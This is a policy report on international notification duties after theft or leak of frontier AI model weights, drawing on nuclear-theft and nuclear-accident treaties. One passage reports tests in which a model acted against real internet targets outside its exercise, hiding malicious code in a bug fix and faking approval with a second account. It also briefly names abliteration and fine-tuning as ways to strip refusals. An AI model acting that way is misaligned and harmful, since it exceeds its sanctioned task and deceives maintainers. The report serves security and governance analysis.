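# Telling other states when frontier AI model weights are stolen or leaked

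## What a weight breach is and what states have promised so far

A modern AI model is stored as a set of files that consist almost entirely of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Developers produce the weights through training, in which thousands of chips adjust them over weeks or months until the network gives good answers. A weight breach happens when a copy of weights that the holder meant to keep restricted leaves the holder's control without permission. Governments worry most about breaches of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

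No treaty yet requires a state to tell other states about a weight breach. States must already report stolen nuclear material, radioactive releases that may cross a border, dangerous disease outbreaks and, within the European Union, some cyber incidents. A rule for weights would likewise have to specify whom to tell, which events count, how fast to report them, through whom and in how much detail. This report calls the message a notice and the state that must send it the notifying state. The notifying state is normally the one with jurisdiction over the developer or over the facility where the breach happened.

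### Why one copy is enough

To run a model, someone needs its weights, a program that applies them in the right order, and enough chips. The program is short and much of it is common knowledge in the field, while chips can be bought despite export controls. The weights are the scarce part because they are expensive to make. Georgakopoulos (2026) points out in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that developing the most advanced systems takes vast computing infrastructure, specialist staff and billions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights gets much of the value of that investment without paying for it.

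A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It would fit on a portable hard drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second could transfer it in under half an hour. To run the model, a thief would have to hold all of it in the memory of AI chips. Four servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each would have enough memory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, prices 16 such chips at around $500,000 in 2025, so the thief's hardware would cost about $1 million. Serving millions of customers would take far more hardware, but an attacker could use the model without serving any.

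Developers can slow the copying by limiting outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic counts such limits among the ten controls on its weights, according to a security blogger's commentary on the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At ten megabits per second, copying the same two terabytes would take more than eighteen days, which gives defenders a chance to notice.

Many of the safeguards that keep a public model from helping with an attack are on the developer's servers, not in the weights, so a stolen copy lacks them. Developers run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They also check who their customers are and watch accounts for misuse. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 to the public but offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, because of its skill at hacking. The two models have identical weights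 and differ only in that Fable 5 has broader classifiers, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

Other safeguards are part of the weights, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. But anyone who holds the weights can remove these refusals with a modest amount of further training on examples of compliance. A quicker technique, abliteration, finds the internal signal associated with refusing and edits the weights so that the model no longer produces it.

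Copying model weights also leaves the originals in place. A stolen canister of plutonium is found missing at the next stocktaking, but a developer whose weights have been copied still has all its files, and its service runs as usual. The evidence is indirect, such as log entries, unusual outgoing traffic, an informant's report, or the model turning up where it should not be. Police can end the danger from stolen plutonium by recovering the canister, but no one can be confident of recovering every copy of the weights, since a thief who deletes one may have kept another. The notifying state will therefore often learn of a breach late and be unsure of it, and it cannot undo the loss.

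The harm from a weight theft shrinks over time because the thief does not receive later versions of the model. How much a breach matters depends on how far the model is ahead of those anyone can already download. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* claims that freely available models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Mythos 5. This is one blogger's opinion, but if it is right, the theft of Mythos 5 would add less danger than Anthropic's precautions suggest, and a notification rule would have to cover whichever models are most advanced at the time rather than a fixed list.

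### Theft, leak, and events that resemble them

In a theft, an intruder or an insider takes the weights for a particular party's use. The obvious case is a foreign intelligence service that wants a secret copy in its own data centre. In a leak, the weights become available to the public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and with Miqu, a Mistral model, in 2024. The two differ in who ends up with the model. An employee can take part in a theft by passing the files to a foreign government, or cause a leak by posting them on a file-sharing network. An insider's involvement matters mostly for detection, because the insider may have been authorised to open the files.

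Notifying other states is more useful after a theft than after a leak. Any government can download leaked files and see what got out, but perhaps only the thief and the developer know about a theft, and sometimes only the thief does.

When a developer deliberately publishes a model's weights, the model is open-weight and there is no breach, however capable it is. A neighbouring state may object to an open release as much as to a leak, since nobody can recall the files in either case. But its objection is to the developer's decision and the law that allowed it, and a duty to report breaches would not address either.

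Unauthorized access to a model is also not a weight breach if no one copies the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which stayed accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and no one accessed the weights. The company could end the access by disabling the key, but that would not stop someone who had a copy of the weights.

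Distillation, in which one developer trains its own model on the answers of another's, is the hard case. Anthropic defines a "distillation attack" as the systematic, unauthorised extraction of those answers by getting round controls such as regional access restrictions (quoted in full in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*). To count an attack as successful, Anthropic looks for roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a real improvement in the copying model at tasks such as coding, hacking or biology. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned that China-based companies were distilling American frontier models in this way (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

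Distillation imitates a model without moving its weights. A rival uses a great many requests, each of which looks ordinary, to build a different model at its own expense, so there is no moment of escape and no lost file for a state to report. A rule that covered distillation would probably produce a constant stream of notices or none at all. There is still a case for treating it as a breach, because the imitation may have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards, which is the direct reason thezvi gives for preventing distillation. Anthropic expects stealing weights to become comparatively more attractive as it closes off distillation and other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

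### Why another state would want to know

A foreign government cannot retrieve the model, but a notice gives it time to prepare. Tests in late July 2026 made clearer what it would need to prepare for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with safeguards off and internet access on. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet that were not part of the exercise. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst of them, it registered accounts through the anonymity network Tor, hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, and used a second account to fake approval for the change. Software of that kind runs in every country, and a stolen copy of the model would give the same skill to someone who intends to cause damage.

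With a few days' warning, a government can speed up security updates at its hospitals and power companies and put its response teams on alert. Learning of a theft could also give it good reason to replace its old encryption sooner than planned. The NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption. An adversary who stole those discoveries could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

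A notice can also help investigators recognise when the copy has been used in an attack. The developer knows how its model tends to write code, which tools it uses most and what mistakes it makes, and investigators could compare samples of its output with the attack. It is uncertain how well this would work if the thief had retrained the copy.

A state also has its own laboratories to protect. Someone who has stolen weights from one developer could use the same method on another, because developers share cloud providers, contractors and software. On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers with ties to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and FBI. The tool automates attacks and lets its users target many organisations in rapid succession, according to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem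 Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. If thieves of weights work the same way, the next laboratory may have days rather than months to prepare.

### How well the laboratories guard their weights

The usual yardstick is a scale from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation. It has five security levels, which differ in the attacker that the defences should be able to stop:

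| Level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state services |
| 5 | Those services' top-priority operations |

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stand at or just below level 3. The newspaper relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper on the record that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal.

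The objection is reasonable but makes little difference. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who string together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher bar. In May 2025 the company had already widened the exclusion for insiders in its security standard from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, according to the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023).

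The public evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Apart from the unnamed sources and Rosen's judgment, it consists of one break-in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into the company with the help of an Anthropic model. A break-in is not a weight breach unless a copy of the weights gets out. Still, a firm of that size is far less capable than the attackers of levels 4 and 5.

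The protections Rosen lists include cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access, and each could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Until they are, a government that hosts a frontier laboratory should assume that a capable foreign service could take the weights, possibly without anyone noticing for some time.

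### What governments have put in writing

The closest thing to an international promise on this subject is a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Élysée published it that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

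Accounts of who signed differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaving out the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Dutch list is the better guide because it comes from a signatory, but it dates from the day after the signing, and others may have joined since.

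The number of signatories matters less than who is missing. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but a duty between states would fall on the US government, which has jurisdiction over them.

The passage on incidents says that developers, researchers and policy makers "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but it doesn't specify who tells whom, about what or by when. The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but none undertakes to build one. They only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, so that governments and companies classify incidents the same way and share timely information, among themselves and with each other, about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and other early signals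 of serious harm. They also recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government that signed this could keep quiet about a stolen model without breaking any specific promise.

The drafters could have used a stronger verb, as they did in the next paragraph, where policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" to whistleblowers. That wording makes clear who must act and what they must provide.

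The incident passage does not mention weights, so it is also unclear which thefts and leaks it covers. A theft by hacking is surely a serious cyber incident. A leak by someone with lawful access is harder to classify, and would probably have to count as an early signal of harm. Elsewhere in the declaration, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", which by definition excludes a stolen copy. They acknowledge the risk that people will strip safeguards from models, including by abliteration, but make no specific commitment on it.

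Two proposals from the same month might go further. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", whose planned subjects include the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. A duty to report weight breaches would fit under that heading, and the United States and China both belong to the G20. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera (November 2026) in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Neither agreement exists yet, so the wording of any duty to notify is still open.

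*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a private proposal, goes further on reporting than states have. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and set up an International Superintelligence Agency to police the ban. Its article on training requires states to tell the agency before any run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations begins, and to report and halt any larger run they discover. The draft therefore specifies who receives reports and what triggers them, which the Paris signatories did not agree on. But these reports are about training, and neither this article nor the earlier ones require states to report a stolen model. By the draft's own logic that is a serious gap, because frontier models from before the ban would still exist as files unless their owners destroyed them, and a thief could use them without any training. The agency could also ask for copies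 of the models it monitors, including finished ones, and would then hold weights that someone might want to steal.

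## Which states to tell, on the model of the nuclear theft rule

The closest existing rule to a duty to report stolen weights covers stolen plutonium and uranium. It is in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), which opened for signature in 1980. Its parties amended it in 2005, and the amendment took effect in 2016. A state that knows of a theft must inform other states, but it chooses which ones. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a government could comply by telling only two allies about a stolen frontier model.

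### Article 5, phrase by phrase

The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) gives the amended text, which sets out the duty in Article 5(2)(a). If there is a theft, a robbery or some "other unlawful taking" of nuclear material, or a "credible threat" of one, a state party must take suitable steps to tell the states that "appear to it to be concerned", and must do so "as soon as possible". It must also inform the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and other relevant organisations, but only "where appropriate".

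Article 5 covers a wide range of events. "Other unlawful taking" should include an employee walking out with material he was allowed to handle. The article also sets no minimum quantity, so in principle the theft of a gram counts. A separate article lets a state exempt small or unattractive amounts from its protection measures, but that exemption does not extend to Article 5. A pure accident does not count because nobody has taken anything, so a rule for weights in the same words would miss a developer that published its own model by mistake.

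"Shall" makes the duty binding, but the state only has to make an effort. "As soon as possible" sets no deadline, and it is unclear whether the period starts with the theft, its discovery or its confirmation. A government could spend weeks confirming a theft and still argue that it reported as soon as it could.

The words "appear to it" give the notifying state the most discretion. The convention sets no test for which states are concerned, such as distance from the theft or the likely destination of the material. A state that is left out may never learn that it had grounds to complain. Telling the IAEA is close to optional, even after a confirmed theft.

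The duty falls on "a State Party", which need not be the one that lost the material. A government whose police find stolen uranium, or whose spies hear of a theft abroad, could therefore also have to notify other states. A duty this broad would be useful for model weights, since a foreign intelligence service may notice a stolen model before its developer does.

The sentence that introduces these duties causes a further difficulty, because it requires cooperation "in accordance with their national law" and for any state "that so requests". Read strictly, a state would have to report a theft only when asked, which would make the duty nearly useless, because nobody can ask about a theft they have not heard of. The condition came from Euratom, the European nuclear community. According to the European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention on the Physical Protection*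 (1979), Euratom's negotiators had instructions to accept a duty of cooperation and assistance only if it depended on a request, and their amendment became the basis of the final text. Their concern was about having to give help, so the better reading is that the duty to inform applies without a request. But *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material 1979*, a legal commentary written for Commonwealth states, finds no clear guide to interpretation in the published negotiating documents. A treaty on weights could avoid the problem by putting the duty to inform in a separate article.

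Outside checks on the notifying state's judgment are weak. A party can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any party may opt out of this when it joins the convention. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2008) recommended that the United States opt out for the amendment. A state may also withhold information that its national law protects or whose disclosure would endanger its security.

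### What changed in 2005

The amendment barely changed the theft rule. The 1980 version, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*, already had the words "which appear to it to be concerned". It referred only to "international organizations", and the amendment added the IAEA by name. The original rule also covered thefts from domestic storage, but Pakistan entered a reservation on domestic material, and 17 parties had objected to it by 2002. Many reservations of that kind would seriously weaken a weights treaty, since most weights would be stolen from a data centre in the developer's own country.

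The parties had plenty of time to tighten the wording, but they still let the notifying state choose which states to tell. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006) traces the work back to 1999 and records that the conference adopted the amendment by consensus, with 88 states parties present. Governments negotiating over model weights would probably ask for the same freedom to choose.

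The amendment added a paragraph on sabotage, meaning a deliberate act against nuclear material or a nuclear facility that could expose people or the environment to radiation. If a state knows of a credible threat of sabotage in another country, it must "decide on appropriate steps" to inform that country as soon as possible. If sabotage happens on its own territory, it must take steps to inform the states that are, "in its view", likely to be affected by radiation.

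The phrase "in its view" still leaves the judgment to the notifying state, but here the judgment is about something specific. A neighbour that received no warning could use wind and radiation measurements to argue that the decision was unreasonable, whereas a state left out after a theft has no comparable standard to appeal to. The duty to warn of threats abroad would also suit model weights. If a government learned of a plan to steal weights from a foreign laboratory, it would have to consider how to warn the laboratory's host state, even though its own developers were safe.

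### The military exclusion

The 1980 convention applied only to material "used for peaceful purposes", which excluded military material by implication. According to the Commonwealth commentary, this is because military material is already under strict control, or at least should be. The amendment made the exclusion explicit. US officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the explicit wording was meant to avoid compromising national security, and that several countries had tried to weaken the language during the negotiations, some by expressly including military material. A state therefore has no duty under the CPPNM to report a theft of plutonium from its weapons programme. The committee expected the United States to help recover such material voluntarily where its own security allowed.

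The exclusion for military material would work badly for weights. A developer can sell the same model to hospitals and to a defence ministry, and a thief would get the same weights from the ministry's network as from the developer. The nuclear wording also exempts any facility that contains military material. Applied to computing, this would exempt a whole data centre, including every civilian model in it, because of one military copy.

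A narrower exclusion would cover only models that exist solely in military versions. If a thief took a commercial model from a military network, the state would report the theft but could withhold which copy was taken. Governments may refuse even that, given how firmly they defended the nuclear exclusion. The fallback would then be voluntary notice for military copies, but the exemption for whole facilities should still be removed.

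### How states report nuclear thefts in practice

The CPPNM does not require anyone to publish or count the notices states send each other, so it is hard to tell how often states comply. One notice is public because Iraq asked the UN to circulate it. In the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 July 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2014), the ambassador cited Article 5(2) and reported that terrorist groups had seized nuclear material at the University of Mosul. He listed about 39.6 kilograms of uranium compounds, along with a little thorium, which the convention's definition of nuclear material does not include.

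Militants had held Mosul since 9 June, and Iraq had joined the convention only on 7 July, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security lapse in Iraq*. The convention binds a new member only thirty days after it joins, so Iraq was citing a duty it did not yet have. It notified "the international community" and asked for help, without trying to identify the concerned states. Iraq's letter warned that the nuclear material could be used in weapons of mass destruction, but the IAEA initially assessed it as low-grade and posing no significant risk. This case does not show how a government behaves when it would rather hide a theft, because Iraq wanted the attention.

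Most of the public figures come from the Incident and Trafficking Database, which the IAEA set up in 1995 and to which states report voluntarily. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives the latest totals: 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024. The IAEA attributes the rise to states reporting older cases. It is unclear from the figures whether the other 111 states had no incidents or chose not to report them.

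Few of the entries are about serious crime. Only 359 of the incidents were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The IAEA (2025) counted just three in 2024, and most of the rest involved things like unauthorised disposal or the discovery of stray material. The database is partly meant to help states find patterns and weaknesses, and late reports are still useful for that. A similar database of weight breaches would be worth having for the same reason, but governments could not rely on it for timely warnings.

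The best-documented case of rapid reporting falls outside the CPPNM. On 2 December 2013, armed thieves in Tepojaco, near Mexico City, stole a truck carrying the head of a hospital radiotherapy machine to a waste store. The head contained a cobalt-60 source that, unshielded, could kill someone who stayed close to it for between a few minutes and an hour. The CPPNM covers plutonium and uranium but not other radioactive materials, so it did not require Mexico to tell anyone.

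Mexico reported the theft to the IAEA the next day under the Early Notification Convention and a companion treaty on assistance, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Incident in Hueypoxtla* (2022). The agency confirmed the message with Mexico's contact point and posted it the same day on a secure website for member states' contact points. The United States asked for more information and offered to help with the search. Police found the empty machine head on 4 December, and on 10 December a robot put the source into a shielded container.

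Mexico's foreign ministry had also informed the embassies of the United States and the Netherlands on the day of the theft, though it is unclear from the IAEA account whether these were foreign embassies or Mexico's own. Once the notice was on the website, other governments did not have to rely on Mexico to judge which states were concerned. A state that thought the theft mattered to it could ask for details, as the United States did.

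### Which states a stolen model concerns

If a thief copies the weights of a frontier model from a developer that also keeps copies in rented data centres in two other countries, those two states have a strong claim to be told. They can order the data centres to preserve their logs, check whether the thief got in through them, and protect the remaining copies. A state where the thief used servers to move or store the stolen files has a similar claim. Similarly, the CPPNM requires a state in some cases to inform in advance the countries that a shipment of nuclear material will cross. But this meaning of "concerned" covers only states that can help with the investigation and leaves out most of those that the model could harm.

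States whose companies use the model are also at risk. Someone with the weights can privately search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then try them on businesses that rely on it. For a widely sold model, though, this definition would include almost every country.

Likely targets of misuse have the most to lose, but the notifying state would have to guess who they are. If it suspects a particular government, it will probably warn that government's rivals, and anyone who sees the list of recipients can work out whom it suspects. If the thief is a criminal group, the targets could be anywhere. A rule that relied on such guesses would give the notifying state as much freedom to choose whom to tell as the CPPNM does.

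A rule with the words "appear to it" lets the notifying state judge which states to tell, and it would probably tell its allies. They are the easiest to tell because it trusts them with secrets, and it may want their help in return. But governments can already warn their allies without a treaty, and alliances are a poor guide to which states are at risk. A hospital in a non-aligned country may run the same vulnerable software as one in an allied country.

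Telling all parties avoids guesswork and favouritism, but the thief of a frontier model may be the intelligence service of one of those parties, which would then learn that the developer had discovered the theft. Governments might therefore delay the notice or put very little in it. The CPPNM's drafters had less reason to worry about alerting the thief. The preamble to the amended convention refers to terrorism and organised crime, and most governments are on the same side against those threats.

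The most workable rule would probably require prompt, detailed notice to states that host copies of the model, states whose networks the thief used, and states with their own frontier developers, which may be robbed next. All other parties would get a shorter notice once the developer had secured its remaining copies. Any party could ask to join the first group, and the notifying state would have to give reasons for refusing. The treaty would also need an exception for a state suspected of the theft.

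This arrangement favours rich countries, because they have most of the data centres and all the leading laboratories. A poor country with old software and few security staff could be in more danger but would be told later. The delay for the second group should therefore be short, and the shorter notice should still describe what the stolen model can do, because governments need that information to prepare.

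### When nobody can prove that the weights were copied

A developer may find that an intruder reached the machines that hold its weights but have no proof that the intruder copied anything. Whether the nuclear rule would cover this depends on the meaning of "credible threat", which most naturally refers to a theft that may still happen. On that reading, there is clearly a threat while the intruder is inside the network, and the state should report it. Once the developer has shut the intruder out, any copying has already happened, so an unproven theft is no longer literally a threat.

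World Nuclear News reads the phrase more broadly, as covering a credible threat that an unauthorised removal has already happened. The convention's next sub-paragraph gives this reading some support. It has states exchange information for purposes that include "verifying the integrity of the shipping container", which would be pointless if they always knew whether anything was missing. But a government that wanted to keep quiet could still defend the narrower reading.

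The broad reading also has a drawback, because companies suffer intrusions all the time. When the Indian firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI, its researchers were looking for security flaws, so a threat of theft would hardly have been credible even if they had come near the weights. A foreign intelligence service with the same access would pose a more credible threat. A treaty on weights should have a separate rule for past events, requiring a notice when there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has copied the weights. The notice could include a plain statement that the developer is not sure they were copied.

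### Where the comparison with nuclear material breaks down

Stealing weights means copying them, so it leaves no shortage for a stocktaking to find, as stealing plutonium would. A rule that required a shortage would never apply to weights, but under the CPPNM a credible threat of theft is enough. Developers can also keep a register of every authorised copy and log every transfer, so that investigators can recognise unauthorised copies. These records would not reveal a careful theft, but they would give the state firmer grounds for suspicion than a vague report of unusual traffic.

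Unlike plutonium, model weights can be copied, so a thief can sell them and still keep them. A list of concerned states drawn up on the first day may therefore soon be incomplete. But the first stolen copy is still scarce, because few developers have frontier models and the thief may for a while be the only outsider with that particular one. A notice is most useful in that period, and the notifying state should add recipients as it learns where the copies have gone.

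The most serious difference is that nobody can be sure of getting weights back. Much of Article 5(2) concerns recovering and returning stolen material, so a critic could argue that the duty to inform loses its purpose when recovery is impossible. But stolen material often goes unrecovered in nuclear practice also, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that this is true of more than 59% of the thefts during transport in the IAEA database. This only partly answers the objection, because most of the material reported as stolen or lost consists of industrial and medical sources, whose danger fades as they decay.

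The sabotage paragraph is a better precedent for stolen weights than the theft paragraph in the same article. After an attack on a reactor, the state must inform its neighbours so that they can limit the harm from escaped radiation, even though there may be nothing to recover. Governments have thus accepted that a warning can be worth sending even when the loss is permanent. The likely harm to a state is therefore a better test of whether to tell it about stolen weights than its ability to help recover them.

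## When a leak affects other states, on the model of the nuclear accident rule

Under the Early Notification Convention of 1986, a government must warn other states when a nuclear accident could harm them. Governments wrote it after the Soviet Union kept quiet for almost three days about the explosion at Chernobyl. Its structure would suit a rule for model weights. One large difference is that anyone with a detector can measure radiation that drifts across a border, but other states have no similar way to detect that a model has been privately stolen.

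### From Chernobyl to a treaty in five months

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in the early hours of Saturday, 26 April 1986. Radiation began to rise at some Swedish monitoring stations on Sunday, but the alarm came only on Monday. At half past seven that morning, detectors at the Forsmark nuclear plant north of Stockholm picked up radiation on an employee's shoes, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. Staff could not find the source, and managers evacuated about 800 people from the plant.

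The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the hours that followed. The institute heard of the readings at about 10:00 and convened its emergency task force at 10:30. At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran air samplers designed to detect nuclear tests. Its scientists could tell from the mix of radioactive elements in their latest Stockholm sample that there had been a reactor accident somewhere. Wind data pointed to the western Soviet Union, and by about 13:00 they had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

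Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time. At 21:00 a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. The statement did not mention radiation or other countries.

Experts from 62 states drafted the convention in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, as the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect on 27 October. It now has 133 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The drafters could work this fast partly because the United States had proposed a convention in 1981 and the IAEA had already issued guidelines,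 though governments had not been ready to adopt binding rules. Governments might also not take up a convention on model weights until after a serious theft, which is a good reason to draft one beforehand.

### Four conditions and a duty to notify

Article 1 sets out the trigger. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) contains four conditions, all of which must hold:

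1. The accident involves a listed facility or activity of a state party, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. The list covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel and waste plants, transport and storage, medical and industrial sources, and power supplies in space objects.
2. Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape.
3. The release has crossed an international border or may do so.
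4. The release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The release must be at least likely, but the rule only requires that it "may" cross a border and "could" matter on the other side. No one needs to have suffered harm. The lawyer Berthold Moser notes in a commentary reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) that the usual definition of an accident requires actual damage, and that the convention extends it to probable damage.

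*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the trigger as a test of spread rather than severity, because the accident's severity at home makes no difference. The paper is right about severity at home, but the fourth condition tests severity abroad, so a state need not report a trivial release that drifts over its border.

When all four conditions hold, Article 2 requires the state to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and the states that are or may be "physically affected", and then to supply further details "promptly". "Forthwith" sets no deadline in hours, so the wording is hardly firmer than the "as soon as possible" of the nuclear theft rule. Unlike the theft rule, however, Article 2 gives the state no choice about telling the IAEA, which must pass the notice on to all parties, so a government cannot comply by telling only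 friendly states.

### A threshold without a number

The convention does not define "radiological safety significance". On the last day of the talks, experts from Switzerland, Portugal, Canada, Austria and Luxembourg criticised the wording or asked for a clearer definition. The Dutch expert pointed out that the state where the accident happened would initially judge both what counts as significant and how likely the accident is to affect another state. The Italian expert refused to join the consensus on the convention's scope for much the same reason.

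The Swiss expert expected governments to interpret the term very differently, as they had just done with the international radiation limits. But the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection found that the countermeasures and action levels in various countries agreed reasonably well. Even so, a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that a release was not significant.

Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a more objective trigger. A state would also have had to notify others whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Some experts objected that the IAEA's board had asked only for a treaty on accidents with possible effects across borders. The Dutch expert favoured including such a test explicitly, but conceded that no wording for it could win general approval. He maintained that Article 1 implied it anyway.

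Defenders of the vague wording can reply that a numerical radiation threshold would have blocked agreement. The record supports them only indirectly, since none of the rival drafts attached to it contains a number. But if governments could not agree on a test based on their own emergency measures, they would probably not have agreed on a radiation threshold within four weeks.

Two suggestions from the talks would reduce the problem without putting a number in the treaty. The Swedish expert thought neighbouring countries could set well-defined trigger levels in agreements among themselves. The Australian expert urged governments to interpret the unclear terms liberally and presume in favour of notifying. A treaty on weights could adopt both by putting a general test in the main text and figures in a technical annex that experts update, and by treating doubtful cases as reportable.

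### Applying the first three conditions to weights

The list for weights should cover every authorised copy of a frontier model, wherever it is, just as the nuclear list covers any reactor. A list of buildings would work badly because developers keep copies in their own data centres, with cloud providers and sometimes with government customers, and an employee may put one on a laptop.

The convention makes one state responsible for each accident. For a ship this is normally the state of registration, and for a space object the state that launched it. The US expert welcomed this clarity, because shared responsibility could cause confusion in a crisis. If a thief copies weights from a data centre that the developer rents abroad, the developer's home state is probably the clearest choice, because it can question the company and knows most about the model. The state that hosts the data centre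 should have to alert the home state.

A treaty on weights would also have to drop the word "accident". The Australian expert took the word to include sabotage and terrorist attacks, but that meaning is not explicit in the convention, and the treaty should clearly cover theft.

The second condition is easy to apply to weights, which have escaped once a copy leaves the holder's control. But "likely to occur" refers to the future, so it needs the same addition as "credible threat" in the nuclear theft rule to cover copying that has probably already happened.

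The border condition excludes few breaches. A public leak can cross any border immediately, because anyone with an internet connection can download the files. A private theft may cross only one, if a foreign intelligence service copies the files from the developer's data centre to its own, and nobody else may see it happen. A domestic criminal might keep the files in the country but could send them abroad within hours, so the state cannot rule out a crossing.

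The weights do not have to leave the country to cause harm elsewhere. A thief could run the model domestically and use it to attack a foreign hospital over the internet. The test should therefore be whether the model's effects, rather than its files, could reach another state, and "physically affected" would be the wrong phrase. A frontier model will almost always meet this test, so it will not separate serious breaches from minor ones. The test is still worth including because it prevents a government from treating a theft as a purely domestic matter.

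Other states are also much less able to check whether a state has met its duty to notify than they are after a nuclear accident. Swedish scientists worked out the likely source of the fallout within hours of the alarm at Forsmark, and Moscow could not deny it for long. Detection does not always lead to an admission, and no state has accepted responsibility for the ruthenium that European monitors picked up in 2017. But a private theft of weights may leave other countries nothing to detect, and a government could hide it for years.

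### What could replace "safety significance"

Because the border test excludes almost nothing, which breaches matter depends on the fourth condition. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. They object that developers cannot see what happens after a theft, so under a rule that requires confirmed harm, a breach may be detected only when the damage is severe and irreversible. They would escalate immediately if the model's "unmitigated capabilities", meaning what it can do without safeguards, would add significantly to the risk of misuse. This is a better starting point, but it still needs a way to measure what counts as significant.

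The most direct measure of the model's capability is how well it does on tests of hacking or of helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers of frontier models often run such tests before release, so the state may already have results when it learns of the theft.

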